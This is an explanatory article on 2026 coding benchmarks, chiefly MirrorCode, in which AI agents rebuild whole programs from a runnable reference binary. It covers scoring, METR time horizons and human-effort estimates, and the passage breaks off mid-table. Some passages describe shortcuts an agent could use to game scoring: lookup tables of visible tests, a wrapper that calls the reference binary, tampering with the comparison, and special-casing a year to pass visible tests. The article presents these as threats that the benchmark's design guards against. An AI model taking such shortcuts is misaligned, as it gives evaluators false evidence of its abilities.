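# Benchmarks that ask AI to rebuild whole software programs

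## Why benchmarks moved from single fixes to whole programs

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare AI models. Coding benchmarks test how well models write or change software. In 2026 several research groups published a new type of coding benchmark, in which an AI system receives a working program, usually without its source code (the human-readable text that programmers write), and has to produce a new program that behaves the same way. The research institute Epoch AI developed one of these, *MirrorCode*, with METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. Epoch AI believes that a human engineer without AI would need months to rebuild the most complex programs in MirrorCode. Another, *ProgramBench*, is by Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Meta.

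### How an AI system works on code

Large language models read and write text in tokens, which are typically short words or parts of longer ones. A model's context window is the maximum number of tokens it can take in at once. Researchers usually also set a token budget, which caps the total number of tokens the model may read and write in one run.

A model by itself only produces text. To do engineering work it needs a scaffold, which is software that connects it to tools such as a command line and a file editor. The scaffold also feeds the results back to the model, manages what stays in the context window and controls when the run ends. A model that works in this loop is an agent. It might write a file, try to build the program, read the error message, change two lines and try again, repeating this for hours.

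A run of that length generates far more text than the context window holds. Scaffolds handle this through compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the run with a summary. The model then continues without any details the summary left out. *RepoMod-Bench* (Li, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) lists compaction among the techniques that let current agents handle codebases much larger than any context window.

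Benchmarks usually score software with automated tests, which are short pieces of code that run the software on a chosen input and compare the result with an expected one, so nobody has to judge the work by eye. For example, the Unix utility `dirname` removes the last part of a file path. A test could run it on `/home/ana/notes.txt`, and the software would pass only if it returned `/home/ana`.

### One issue, one fix

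SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and became the standard coding benchmark of the following years. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), each problem comes from an issue (a bug report or a request for a change) that developers had already resolved in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the fix, and must write its own fix. Tests that the model never sees then check the fix. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. Others already passed on the old code and should still pass, which catches fixes that break something else.

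In 2024 OpenAI asked software engineers to review 1,699 of these problems, with three reviewers per problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. AI companies then reported scores on it for most of their new models. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting these scores. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. To find out whether the remaining failures came from the models or the problems, OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently, and found material faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. It also found contamination, which means that a benchmark's answers are in a model's training data. Every leading model it checked could reproduce the original human fix, or exact details of the problem text, for at least some tasks. Epoch AI now labels its *SWE-bench Verified* page "Flawed".

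Even a cleaner collection of issues would still have consisted of small tasks, with the model working inside a codebase whose structure other people had settled years before. Yang and colleagues start from this limitation. Someone who builds software from nothing has to choose a programming language, divide the code into parts, decide how to represent data and report errors, and later work within those choices. Benchmarks made of single bugs and single features test almost none of this. According to Epoch AI, many software engineering benchmarks also limit spending to roughly $1 to $10 per task, even for tasks that would take a person weeks.

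### The shortage of long tasks

METR met the same limit in its own measurements. It rates a model by its time horizon, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. To measure this, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon, including some that the model fails. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026 and raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. But METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers the period to February, already describes the larger suite as "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it.

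The estimates became less precise as a result. For Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, METR estimated about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task in the suite might have shifted the result to something like 8 or 20 hours.

METR could not precisely measure Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview. It evaluated an early version in March 2026 and in May reported a time horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* attributes the imprecision to a shortage of long tasks, since only five of the 228 take 16 hours or longer. METR said the suite could still distinguish a much more capable model from the publicly known ones, but could not reliably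 quantify the difference. It now warns on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

Adding more long tasks would be the obvious solution, but they are slow and expensive to make. METR prefers to time skilled people on each task, but by January it had done so for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. Lee calculates that timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000 at METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, assuming an experienced programmer would agree to spend a month on it. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark, METR*, an April 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, says that just part of METR's still incomplete set of human timings took several researcher-years.

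### Specifying and grading months of work

Even with unlimited money for the timings, someone creating a months-long task would still have to specify exactly what the finished software must do and find a way to grade it.

Longer tasks are harder to define and to score. In the LessWrong post *5 hypotheses for why models fail on long tasks*, a one-minute task might be a single ten-line function, which is easy to define and score, while eight hours of work probably involves a good deal of design taste. A month of work tends to involve conversations with the person who wants the software, or qualities such as maintainability that no algorithm checks well. METR (2026), in notes on the limits of its own measure, says that all its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long tasks that people do require collaboration. Lee adds that a real project's goals may change along the way, and that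 colleagues may disagree at the end about whether it went well.

OpenAI's audit shows that tests can be unfair even for a single fix. It covered 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because a strong model kept failing them, so its percentages do not describe the whole set. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow and enforced implementation details that a correct solution did not need. For example, the tests for one problem from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue never mentions that name, so a correct solution that used a different one would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One problem from the mathematics library sympy describes a single fault, but its tests cover three because the original developers repaired all three in the same change. These descriptions were short, and three engineers had already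 reviewed each one. A written brief for several months of work would contain many more gaps of both kinds, and somebody would have to write fair tests for every part of it.

Li and colleagues see the same difficulty in any benchmark where an agent builds a codebase from an open-ended request. Without an objective standard of correctness, the scores are ambiguous.

### An existing program as specification and answer key

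Both problems largely disappear if the task is to rebuild a program that already exists, called the target program. MirrorCode and ProgramBench give the agent the target program's documentation and a reference binary, a copy of the program that the agent can run but not read.

The target program's behaviour serves as the specification. A written specification for `dirname` would have to state what happens when the path contains no slash or ends in one. An agent with the reference binary can run `dirname notes.txt` and get a single dot, or run `dirname /home/ana/` and get `/home`. For a program with dozens of commands, there are thousands of such cases. Nobody has to foresee them all, but the agent still has to work out which ones to try. Yang and colleagues call the program a "comprehensive but opaque oracle" and compare the agent to a developer who keeps asking a product manager what should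 happen in each case.

The expected answers in the tests are outputs recorded from running the target program on many inputs. Since the tests check only output, the agent may choose any language, internal structure and names, and the fault in the pylint problem cannot occur. Yang and colleagues point out that an agent can discover whatever behaviour a test checks by running the same command on the target program's binary. The target program's existence also proves that it is possible to write software with this behaviour.

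Li and colleagues also start from an existing program, but their agents can read its source code and must translate it into another programming language. The same tests, run through the command line or the web interface, work on both the original and the translation.

The arrangement suits programs whose behaviour shows up as text or files, so Li and colleagues had to leave out software with graphical interfaces and code libraries that depend on one particular language. A finite set of tests also never covers everything a large program does, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. Having an existing program doesn't help estimate how long the work would take a person, either. Tom Adamczewski, the senior research engineer at Epoch AI who did most of the engineering on MirrorCode, says the project's figures for human effort are guesses with no data behind them.

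### Raising the difficulty without changing the setup

Adamczewski gave his reason for the format on a podcast that Epoch AI recorded while MirrorCode was still in preparation. He had wanted for some time to find a type of task that could be made harder almost without limit while keeping the same setup. Rebuilding programs fits because the instructions and scoring method stay the same and only the target program changes. The easiest targets are utilities such as `dirname`, some of them ten or a hundred lines long. Type checkers and interpreters, which check or run code, are harder. For the hardest targets, he imagines complicated compilers and projects of tens of millions of lines, on the scale of the Linux kernel.

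MirrorCode has so far used only part of this range. When Adamczewski spoke, its largest programs had around 100,000 lines, including Pkl, a programming language that Apple released in 2024. The top of his scale is about 100 times larger.

A big program may not be a long task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because many people could share them out. A reader who commented on Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), raised this objection to MirrorCode, arguing that most of its programs amount to large collections of simple standalone functions. The objection applies well to a toolkit with forty independent commands, but much less to an interpreter, where a mistake in how the program reads code spoils everything that comes after.

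The exactness of the task helps the agent as well as the grader. Adamczewski observed that agents using compaction could keep working for many times the length of their context window. He attributed this partly to the precise specification, which lets them track their progress. Engineers on ordinary projects lasting several months rarely have such a specification to check their work against. A METR staff member, replying to the LessWrong post about the shortage of long tasks, named MirrorCode as one attempt to fill the gap. The staff member conceded, however, that its tasks had turned out less representative of METR's existing suite and that models seemed to have partly saturated it while it was still in development.

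### From February to June 2026

Li and colleagues at Modelcode AI published RepoMod-Bench in February 2026, with 21 software projects to translate. On 10 April, METR and Epoch AI announced preliminary results from MirrorCode. In METR's release notice, *MirrorCode*, Rein (2026) states that METR funded the project and helped develop it, and claims in the subtitle to have evidence that AI "can already do some weeks-long coding tasks". ProgramBench followed on 6 May with 200 programs. Epoch AI and METR released the full version of MirrorCode in June, with 25 target programs. In *Import AI 466*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark (2026) welcomed the fact that current systems still could not complete MirrorCode's hardest tasks.

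## How a MirrorCode task is set and scored

Each MirrorCode task pairs a target program with a programming language. The agent must write a new program in that language, and it solves the task only if the new program's output matches the target program's on every test.

### What the agent has and what it lacks

The agent works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can create, change and run files but can't reach anything outside. Epoch AI gives it the reference binary, the documentation and a set of visible tests it can use while it works.

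The agent can't read the reference binary. Otherwise, it could use a decompiler to turn the machine code back into something close to source code.

Adamczewski explains in the Epoch AI podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* that the agent can run the reference binary any number of times to work out details the documentation leaves open.

The visible tests show the agent which parts of the program it has to rebuild. Some target programs' names, such as `giac_subset` and `qsv_select`, suggest that the task covers only part of a larger package. Without the visible tests, an agent might spend days on an untested feature and skip one that hundreds of tests cover.

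The agent has no source code and no internet connection. Epoch AI cut off the internet to stop agents from looking up the original code and from downloading third-party packages, the ready-made code that programmers normally build on. If the target program reads a complicated file format, its developers probably used a package for that and called it in a line or two. An agent whose language has no built-in support for the format must write all of that code itself. Adamczewski's line counts for the target programs leave out such packages, so they can understate how much the agent has to do.

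Epoch AI considers the tasks fair because the agent has enough information to solve them, though it still has to think of the right inputs to try. The visible tests help a great deal because they show what kind of input to expect in the held-out tests, which the agent never sees.

After the preliminary results in April, Clark (2026) warned readers of *Import AI 453* to keep this support in mind, describing MirrorCode as evidence about systems that imitate other software "when they get a lot of help". The target programs also have a canonical output, meaning one correct output for each input. Much ordinary software does not, since two good designs for a shopping website, for example, could differ on every screen.

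### How the agent keeps working for days

Epoch AI uses a simple scaffold based on the ReAct agent in Inspect, an open-source library for running AI evaluations. In a ReAct ("reasoning and acting") agent, the model alternates between writing out its reasoning and calling a tool.

The agent has a command-line shell for compiling code and running programs, and a tool called `text_editor` for reading and changing files. A third tool, `evaluate_testcases`, runs the agent's current code against the visible tests without ending the session. When the agent thinks it has finished, it calls `submit`.

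Of these, `evaluate_testcases` does most to make long runs possible, because it lets the agent measure its progress at any time. If fewer tests pass after a change, the change broke something and the agent can undo it.

On larger programs the scaffold has to use compaction, and a summary of several days' work leaves out a lot. The agent can recover most of what it loses, because the code is still in its files and the visible tests and reference binary are still in the sandbox. For example, it can trigger an error again to see the exact wording of the message, or run `evaluate_testcases` to find at least some of the unfinished features.

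The agent's reasons for its earlier choices are harder to recover. It may have tried one way of organising the program, found after several hours that it didn't work and switched to another. If neither the summary nor a file records this, the agent may repeat the failed attempt. It can reduce this risk by keeping notes in the sandbox.

The scores measure how well a model performs in this simple scaffold, with this loop and these four tools. The same model might perform better in a more elaborate scaffold, for example one in which several copies of it divide the work and check each other's code.

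### An invented run on `cal`

The calendar utility `cal`, one of the simpler programs in the set, prints a month or a year as a table of days. The following run is invented, including its numbers, but `cal` behaves in it as it does on many Linux systems. Suppose the task requires a version in the language Go, and the agent can see 660 of the 1,000 tests.

The agent first reads the manual and learns that `cal 2 2024` prints February 2024, and that the program changes calendars in September 1752. Britain switched that month from the Julian calendar to the Gregorian calendar used today and dropped eleven days, so `cal 9 1752` prints the 14th straight after the 2nd.

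Next the agent tries commands on the reference binary. It runs `cal 24` and gets the calendar for the year 24, not 2024. It runs `cal 13 2024`, which asks for a month that doesn't exist, and records the exact error message. It also passes some output through a tool that makes spaces visible and finds that the program pads short lines with spaces at the end. These spaces are normally invisible on screen, but a rebuild without them would fail almost every test.

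The agent then writes the code, including one function that checks for leap years, another that finds the weekday on which a month begins, and a third that lays out the table. The code compiles, and the agent calls `evaluate_testcases`. The new program passes 651 of the 660 visible tests.

All nine failures involve months in the 1600s or the first two months of 1700. When the agent runs `cal 2 1700` on both programs, the reference binary prints 29 days and the new program prints 28. In the Gregorian calendar, a year that ends in 00 is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400, so 1700 is not one. In the Julian calendar, every fourth year is a leap year. The agent had correctly removed the eleven days in 1752 but had applied the Gregorian leap-year rule to all earlier years.

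The agent could fix this by treating 1700 as a special case or by applying the Julian rule to every year before the change. The special case would be enough to pass all 660 visible tests, because none of the visible tests in this invented set involves a date before 1600. But it would give the wrong answer for `cal 2 1500`, which one of the 340 held-out tests runs. The agent chooses the general rule, checks a few earlier years against the reference binary, runs the visible tests once more and calls `submit`.

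### How the scoring works

For scoring, Epoch AI copies the agent's code into a second sandbox that doesn't contain the reference binary. Otherwise an agent could match the target program perfectly without rebuilding any of it, by writing a wrapper of a few lines that passes its arguments to the reference binary and prints the output.

The scorer then runs the new program on all the tests and logs its output. Command-line programs normally send results to standard output (stdout) and error messages and warnings to standard error (stderr). Both must match the target program's output character for character, so even an extra space or a differently worded error message counts as a failure. The comparison takes place outside the sandbox where the agent worked, which keeps the agent from tampering with it.

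Each target program has hundreds to thousands of tests. Epoch AI took some from the original program's test suite and some from real-world data, and generated others with the help of language models. Developers tend to write tests for cases they worried about or once got wrong, whereas real-world data shows how people use the program. A language model can quickly produce inputs for features the other two sources miss.

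On average, MirrorCode holds out 34% of a program's tests. If the agent could see every test, it could write a lookup table, a program that only stores each test input with its expected output. With the average split, a lookup table would pass the 66% of tests that the agent can see and almost none of the rest.

Li and colleagues criticise earlier code-translation benchmarks because agents could often see the tests while they worked, memorise them and get inflated scores. Their own benchmark, RepoMod-Bench, hides its tests from the agent, as does ProgramBench. MirrorCode gives the agent more guidance than these two by showing it some examples, so it relies on its held-out tests to catch any program that fits only those examples.

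How well the held-out tests do this depends on how much they differ from the other tests. Both groups come from the same suite, so the held-out tests mostly check whether the new program handles more inputs of a similar kind. In the `cal` example, they catch the agent that special-cased the year 1700. They would not reveal a fault in a feature that no test in the suite covers.

Two programs that produce the same outputs get the same score, even if one is easy to extend and the other is impossible to maintain.

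### Why one failed test matters

Epoch AI counts a task as solved only if the program passes 100% of the tests, both visible and held-out. With thousands of tests, this rule requires more reliability than it may seem to.

The target program gotree, a toolkit for biologists who work with evolutionary trees, has 2,001 tests. Suppose a rebuilt program has a 99.9% chance of passing each test, regardless of its results on the others. It would fail two tests on average, but its chance of passing all of them, as a full solve requires, would be 0.999^2001, or about 13.5%.

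Small changes in reliability have large effects:

| Chance of passing each test | Average number of failed tests | Chance of passing all 2,001 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 20 | about 2 in a billion |
| 99.9% | 2 | 13.5% |
| 99.99% | 0.2 | 81.9% |

A larger test suite also makes an equally good rebuild less likely to count as a solve. With 200 tests instead of 2,001, a program that passes each test 99.9% of the time would pass them all about 82% of the time.

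The true odds are better than this calculation implies because real tests are not independent. A mistake in one function tends to break every test that relies on it. gotree has more than 40 commands. Suppose its tests fell into 40 groups, each covering one command, and all the tests in a group passed or failed together. If each group had a 99.9% chance of passing, the chance of a full solve would be 0.999^40, or about 96%. The odds for a real program will be somewhere between those for fully independent tests and those for fully grouped ones, since some mistakes break a whole command and others affect only one unusual input.

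The agent can also find and repair its failures on the visible tests before it submits. If it repairs them all, only the held-out tests can still fail. With the average split, about 680 of 2,001 tests would be held out. If the agent has a 99.9% chance of passing each one, and assuming independence again, its chance of passing them all is about 51%. An agent therefore has good reason to keep probing the reference binary after it passes every visible test.

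### Full solves or partial credit

The alternative is partial credit, in which a program that passes 95% of the tests scores 95%. This would distinguish a nearly perfect rebuild from one that barely works, but the scores would be misleadingly high. According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, a report on the June release, models that fail to rebuild a program fully still typically pass 90% or more of its tests. Average scores would therefore cluster near the top of the scale, making it hard to tell a strong model from a weaker one.

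A program can also earn partial credit without doing its job. A type checker, for example, reports certain mistakes in code. If half its tests use code with no mistakes, a useless program that always prints "no errors found" would pass half the tests. The lookup table described above would do even better, with about 66%. Giving partial credit only for held-out tests would fix the problem with the lookup table, but not the one with the useless type checker.

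The percentage of tests passed depends on how many tests happen to cover each feature, so it does not show how much of the work is complete. A simple command may have 300 tests while a difficult one has 10. An agent that has passed 90% of the tests may still have most of its work ahead if the remaining failures all come from the hardest part of the program.

The strict rule has its own drawbacks. The best rebuilds of gotree passed 2,000 of its 2,001 tests. Epoch AI says in a note that the one failure was an edge case in a little-used command for changing date annotations, and that these rebuilds do not strictly solve the task. Yet in the main text of the same page, it says that the model "reimplemented gotree". That description is sensible, but it shows that even the benchmark's developers set the strict rule aside when explaining what a model achieved.

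One test could also make a task impossible if its output depended on something the agent can't control. For instance, `cal` without arguments prints the current month, so an answer recorded in June would be wrong in July. One such test in a thousand would lower a model's score by 0.1 points under partial credit, but under the strict rule the model would fail the whole task.

Finally, a strict threshold can make steady progress look sudden. In the table above, increasing the chance of passing each test from 99.9% to 99.99% raises the chance of a full solve from 13.5% to 81.9%, while the average share of tests passed rises by only 0.09 percentage points. Someone who saw only the solve rates might conclude that the newer model had gained a new ability.

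On balance, the strict rule is the better choice for a headline score, because a full solve has a clear meaning and an agent can't reach one by handling only the easy inputs. It works best alongside a slightly looser count, and the June results quoted by Clark include both. Eight of the 25 target programs had no run that passed every test, but for four of those eight, a run passed at least 99% of them.

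### The 25 target programs

The target programs come from seven areas of computing: Unix utilities, data serialisation and querying, bioinformatics, interpreters, static analysis, cryptography, and compression. Serialisation and querying tools store data in standard text formats and search it, while static analysis tools look for problems in source code without running it.

The programs vary widely in size. gotree has about 16,000 lines of code. Clark gives 61,000 lines for Pkl, Apple's configuration language, well below the roughly 100,000 that Adamczewski mentioned before the release. The two may have counted different things. Clark also lists `qsv_select`, which selects and reorders table columns and supposedly has 87,000 lines.

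That last number looks far too high for such a narrow job. Judging by its name, the task covers only `select`, one command in qsv, a large toolkit for working with tables. The line count therefore probably includes a lot of code the task doesn't require. An agent could rebuild `qsv_select` with much less effort than Pkl, even though `qsv_select` has the higher line count. Line counts are a poor guide to difficulty when a task covers only part of a program.

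Epoch AI sorts the 25 programs into Small, Medium and Large, and ten of them are Small. The Decoder names `uuid`, which deals with unique identifiers, and `parseqsv` as examples of Small programs. It reports that every model in the June evaluation could reliably rebuild programs of this size.

The agent may have to write its version in any of six programming languages, whatever language the original was written in. The six include Go, a mainstream language, and Ada, which is now used mainly in fields such as aviation and rail. Epoch AI classes Ada as a low-resource language, meaning there is relatively little Ada code for models to learn from.

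The choice of language can change the difficulty considerably. The original gotree is written in Go, so an agent that must write its version in Go can use the same built-in features as the original developers, and perhaps even recall parts of their code. An agent working in Ada has to do many of the same things another way, and it has seen far fewer examples of Ada code.

Epoch AI has published 22 of the 25 programs. Each pairing of a program with one of the six languages is a task instance, so the public set has 22 × 6 = 132 instances. The other three programs form a private test set, with two in the Medium and Large buckets and one in the Small bucket.

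Keeping these programs private prevents anyone from tuning a model or a scaffold to them, and makes worked solutions less likely to end up in the training data of later models. But because MirrorCode's target programs are open-source, a model may already have been trained on a private program's source code long before the benchmark existed.

### The June evaluation and the leaderboard

Epoch AI and METR evaluated models on the full set for the June release. For its regularly updated leaderboard, Epoch AI uses a different configuration:

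| | June evaluation | Leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Target programs | all 25 | the 15 Medium and Large programs |
| Languages | all six for Small and Medium programs | two for each program |
| Token budget for each run | 1 billion, except on Large programs | 10 billion |
| Time limit for each run | none | 7 days |

The leaderboard's full label is "MirrorCode (ML, +Private, 2L)". ML stands for the Medium and Large buckets, "+Private" means the private programs are included, and 2L stands for two languages, one mainstream and one low-resource. For 13 of the 15 programs, these are Go and Ada.

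Fifteen programs in two languages make 30 tasks. Each model attempts every task three times, for 90 runs in total, using a high reasoning setting if its developer offers one. The model's score is its average solve rate over the 15 programs. Each solved run therefore adds about 1.1 percentage points, and a program solved in all six runs adds about 6.7.

The small number of programs limits how precise the score can be. Suppose a model always solves seven of the 15 programs and never solves the other eight. Its score is 47%, but if the 15 programs are treated as a sample of all the programs Epoch AI might have chosen, the standard error is about 13 points. An equally good selection of 15 could easily have produced a score of 35% or 60%. More runs on the same programs would not reduce this uncertainty. Comparisons between models are somewhat less uncertain than this, because all the models are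 tested on the same programs.

The average also hides differences between languages. A model that solves every task in the mainstream language and none in the low-resource one would score 50%, as would a model that solves half the tasks in each. The first model would be very useful to someone who works in Go but not to someone who works in Ada, so the results for each language are worth checking separately.

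Epoch AI warns that leaderboard scores are not directly comparable with those from June. The leaderboard leaves out the Small programs, which are the easiest part of the benchmark. For example, a model that solves all ten Small programs and six of the other 15 would score 64% on the complete set but 40% on the leaderboard. The larger token budget can raise scores on Medium programs, because an agent that would have run out of tokens in June can continue. The 56% that Epoch AI announced for Claude Opus 4.7 in June comes from the earlier configuration, so a lower leaderboard score for a newer model would not mean that it is worse.

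The time limit could also change the result for the longest tasks. One run on a Large-scale program in June lasted 19 days, and the leaderboard rules would have stopped it after seven.

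## How long the same work would take a person

One agent spent 19 days on a Large program. Epoch AI thinks the hardest programs would take months, but that estimate is for a person, so the two figures measure different things.

The 19 days are the agent's running time, which depends partly on how fast the model produces text, so faster computers could shorten it without making the task easier. The months are an estimate of how long an engineer would need without AI, rather than a time measured by having someone do the task. For gotree, the toolkit for evolutionary trees, Epoch AI gives a running time of 14 hours and an estimated human time of 2–17 weeks, but no measured human time.

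METR measures time horizons by how long tasks take people, so the 12 hours it reported for Claude Opus 4.6 refers to human working time, not how long the model can work alone. According to METR, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR times people

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced METR's method. METR hires and times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asks them to finish as quickly as they can. The original study used more than 800 timed attempts, totaling 2,529 hours of work.

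People succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, not counting a set of very short tasks that take seconds. METR uses only the times from successful attempts. If several people complete a task, it uses the geometric mean of their times, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. For two people who take 2 hours and 8 hours, the geometric mean is √(2 × 8) = 4 hours, while the ordinary average is 5.

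These conventions shorten the time estimates. METR says that using ordinary averages would raise its estimates by about 25%. Counting failed attempts would raise them too, since someone who gives up after ten hours would have needed more than ten to finish. METR left these attempts out because people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task.

Who does the work affects the time even more. Kwa and colleagues also gave agents and people a few issues from METR's own code. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the code's maintainers. The agents' success rates fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers'. METR therefore suggests reading "a two-hour task" as one that would take two hours for a new hire or a freelancer who doesn't know the project.

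METR mostly estimates how long a person would take on long tasks. Its enlarged suite of January 2026 had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but only 5 of them had measured times, one fewer than before the expansion (METR, 2026).

In a March note on the uncertainty in its results, METR (2026) checked the accuracy of such estimates using tasks that had both an estimate and a measured time. About 80% of the estimates were within a factor of 4 of the true length, which for an eight-hour task means between 2 and 32 hours. Single timed attempts were only a little better, with 80% within a factor of about 3, because people differ so much in speed. METR adds that it has probably overestimated the length of most of its longest tasks, since tasks tend to rank among the longest partly because random error made them seem longer than they are.

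### From human times to a time horizon

Once every task has a human time, METR runs an agent on each task several times and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve predicts the agent's chance of success, p, from the task's human time, t:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Kwa and colleagues write this equivalently as a logistic function of log h − log t. Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, because p is one half when t equals h, and β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the agent's actual results most likely.

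Because the formula uses the ratio of t to h, going from a one-hour task to a two-hour task lowers the odds of success as much as going from 10 hours to 20. Suppose an agent has a 50% time horizon of 4 hours and β is 1:

| Human time for the task | t/h | Predicted chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 1/8 | 89% |
| 1 hour | 1/4 | 80% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 50% |
| 16 hours | 4 | 20% |
| 40 hours | 10 | 9% |

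This agent's 80% time horizon is one hour. In general, the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). A smaller β flattens the curve and puts the 80% horizon further below the 50% horizon. If β were 0.6, this agent's 80% horizon would be 24 minutes.

A 50% chance at four hours is an average over tasks of that length, and a model may solve some of them every time and others never. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it solved about a third on every attempt, failed another third on every attempt, and had mixed results on the rest.

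The fitted curve can also give odd results at the edge of the data. METR recalculated the horizon of Opus 4.6 as if the model had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This made its record strictly better, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had actually failed a few very easy tasks, and those failures flattened the curve, so it took longer to drop to 50%. Without those failures, the curve was steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

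With a flat curve, a model can also occasionally succeed on tasks far longer than its horizon. The 50% and 80% horizons of Opus 4.6 imply a β of roughly 0.6. With that slope and a horizon of 12 hours, the formula predicts a 24% chance of success on a task of two working weeks (80 hours) and 8% on one of 17 weeks (680 hours). A model with a 12-hour horizon on METR's suite could therefore still rebuild gotree. These percentages extrapolate far beyond the data, though, because no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours.

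Horizons also differ between kinds of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks where the agent has to use a computer by looking at the screen. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts 50% horizons of years to decades by the end of 2026 on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. MirrorCode's tasks are very easy to check, so even if a model completes ones that would take a person weeks or months, it might not manage tasks of that length in METR's more varied suite.

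### Where the 2–17 weeks come from

The range for gotree first appeared with the preliminary results in April. Epoch AI and METR introduced it with "We guess" in the passage that Clark quoted at the time. Epoch AI's page for the full release introduces the same range with "We believe". For the most complex programs, that page gives an estimate of "months", while Epoch AI's June newsletter gives "weeks to months".

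Neither the page nor the newsletter explains how the team arrived at these figures or whom it consulted. They also don't specify how well the imagined engineer knows the field, which programming language the engineer would use, or how likely the true time is to fall inside the range.

Adamczewski was discussing a different target when he said on Epoch AI's podcast that the human times were guesses without data. That target was CommonMark, an exact specification for turning lightly formatted text into web pages. He guessed that the work would take an experienced engineer "multiple weeks" and called this "extremely speculative". Nothing Epoch AI has said on its web pages since then suggests new measurements, so the change in wording from "guess" to "believe" is no reason to be more confident in the range.

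An engineer could probably still defend either end of the range. Spread over gotree's 40 or so commands, 80 to 680 hours is two to 17 hours per command, including a share of the code for reading and storing trees, which most of the commands need. Two hours would be fast for someone who also has to discover every detail of a command's output, and 17 would be slow for the simpler commands.

METR's record with its own estimates gives a rough check on the width of the 2-to-17-week range. The range extends by a factor of about 2.9 on either side of its geometric midpoint, 5.8 weeks, whereas METR needed a factor of 4 to cover 80% of its estimates. If the gotree estimate is centred on 5.8 weeks and is as accurate as METR's usually are, the true time has about a 70% chance of falling inside the range and a 15% chance of being less than two weeks.

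On that basis, the "weeks-long" label for gotree is probably right. But METR checked its estimates on much shorter tasks. Even the low end of the gotree range is more than twice as long as anything in METR's suite, and people may be worse at estimating months of work than hours.

### What the width of the range means for a trend

Seventeen weeks is 8.5 times two weeks, or about three doublings (2 × 2 × 2 = 8). If time horizons double every four months, progress from two-week tasks to 17-week tasks takes about a year. The rate itself depends on the period METR uses to calculate it, as the figures from METR show:

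| Models included | Doubling time | Time from 2-week to 17-week tasks |
|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 196 days | about 20 months |
| since 2023 | 131 days | about 13 months |
| since 2024 | 89 days | about 9 months |

The gotree result could therefore be on the trend in AI progress or most of a year ahead of it. It is good evidence that models can do some very long tasks, but weak evidence about how fast they are improving.

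A consistent error would do less harm. If every human time in a benchmark were three times too long, every model's horizon would be too, and the doubling time would stay the same. Kwa and colleagues make this argument about METR's trend, which they think would hold even if the times were off by a factor of 10. The argument fails if the error grows with the length of the task. METR raises this concern about its own suite, where most of the longer tasks have only estimated times, and says it could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025. The problem is greater for MirrorCode, because its programs range from a few lines to tens of thousands, and the time for `dirname` is unlikely to be off by the same factor as the time for Pkl.

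### Lines of code as a substitute

If nobody has timed a person on a program, its number of lines seems to offer a more objective measure of the work. Software managers have used line counts this way for decades. The best-known formula is the basic version of COCOMO, the Constructive Cost Model, which the software engineer Barry Boehm published in his 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics*. He based the model on the records of 63 completed projects. For small teams working on familiar kinds of software, the formula is:

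effort in person-months = 2.4 × (thousands of lines of code)^1.05

For the 16,000 lines of gotree, the formula gives 2.4 × 16^1.05, or about 44 person-months. Boehm counted 152 working hours in a person-month, so the total is about 6,700 hours. That is roughly 10 times the top of Epoch AI's range and 84 times the bottom.

Most of this gap exists because COCOMO estimates a different job, which runs from the start of design to the end of testing and includes management and documentation. gotree's original developers had to decide what each command should do, design its options and output, and write the manual and the tests. Someone who rebuilds gotree is given all of this. The exponent of 1.05 also means that large projects take more effort per line than small ones, partly because bigger teams spend more time coordinating, which an engineer working alone doesn't have to do. Boehm's projects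 also date from the 1960s and 1970s, when programmers had much slower computers and far fewer tools.

Even for the work the formula was designed for, Boehm found that the basic version came within a factor of 2 of the real effort only 60% of the time. Its result for gotree is best read as a rough estimate of the effort to create such a program in the first place, and a very loose upper limit on the effort to rebuild it.

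Applying the formula to other MirrorCode programs shows a more basic problem with line counts:

| Target program | Lines of code | COCOMO estimate |
|---|---|---|
| CommonMark | 16,000 | 44 person-months |
| gotree | 16,000 | 44 person-months |
| Pkl | 61,000 | 180 person-months |
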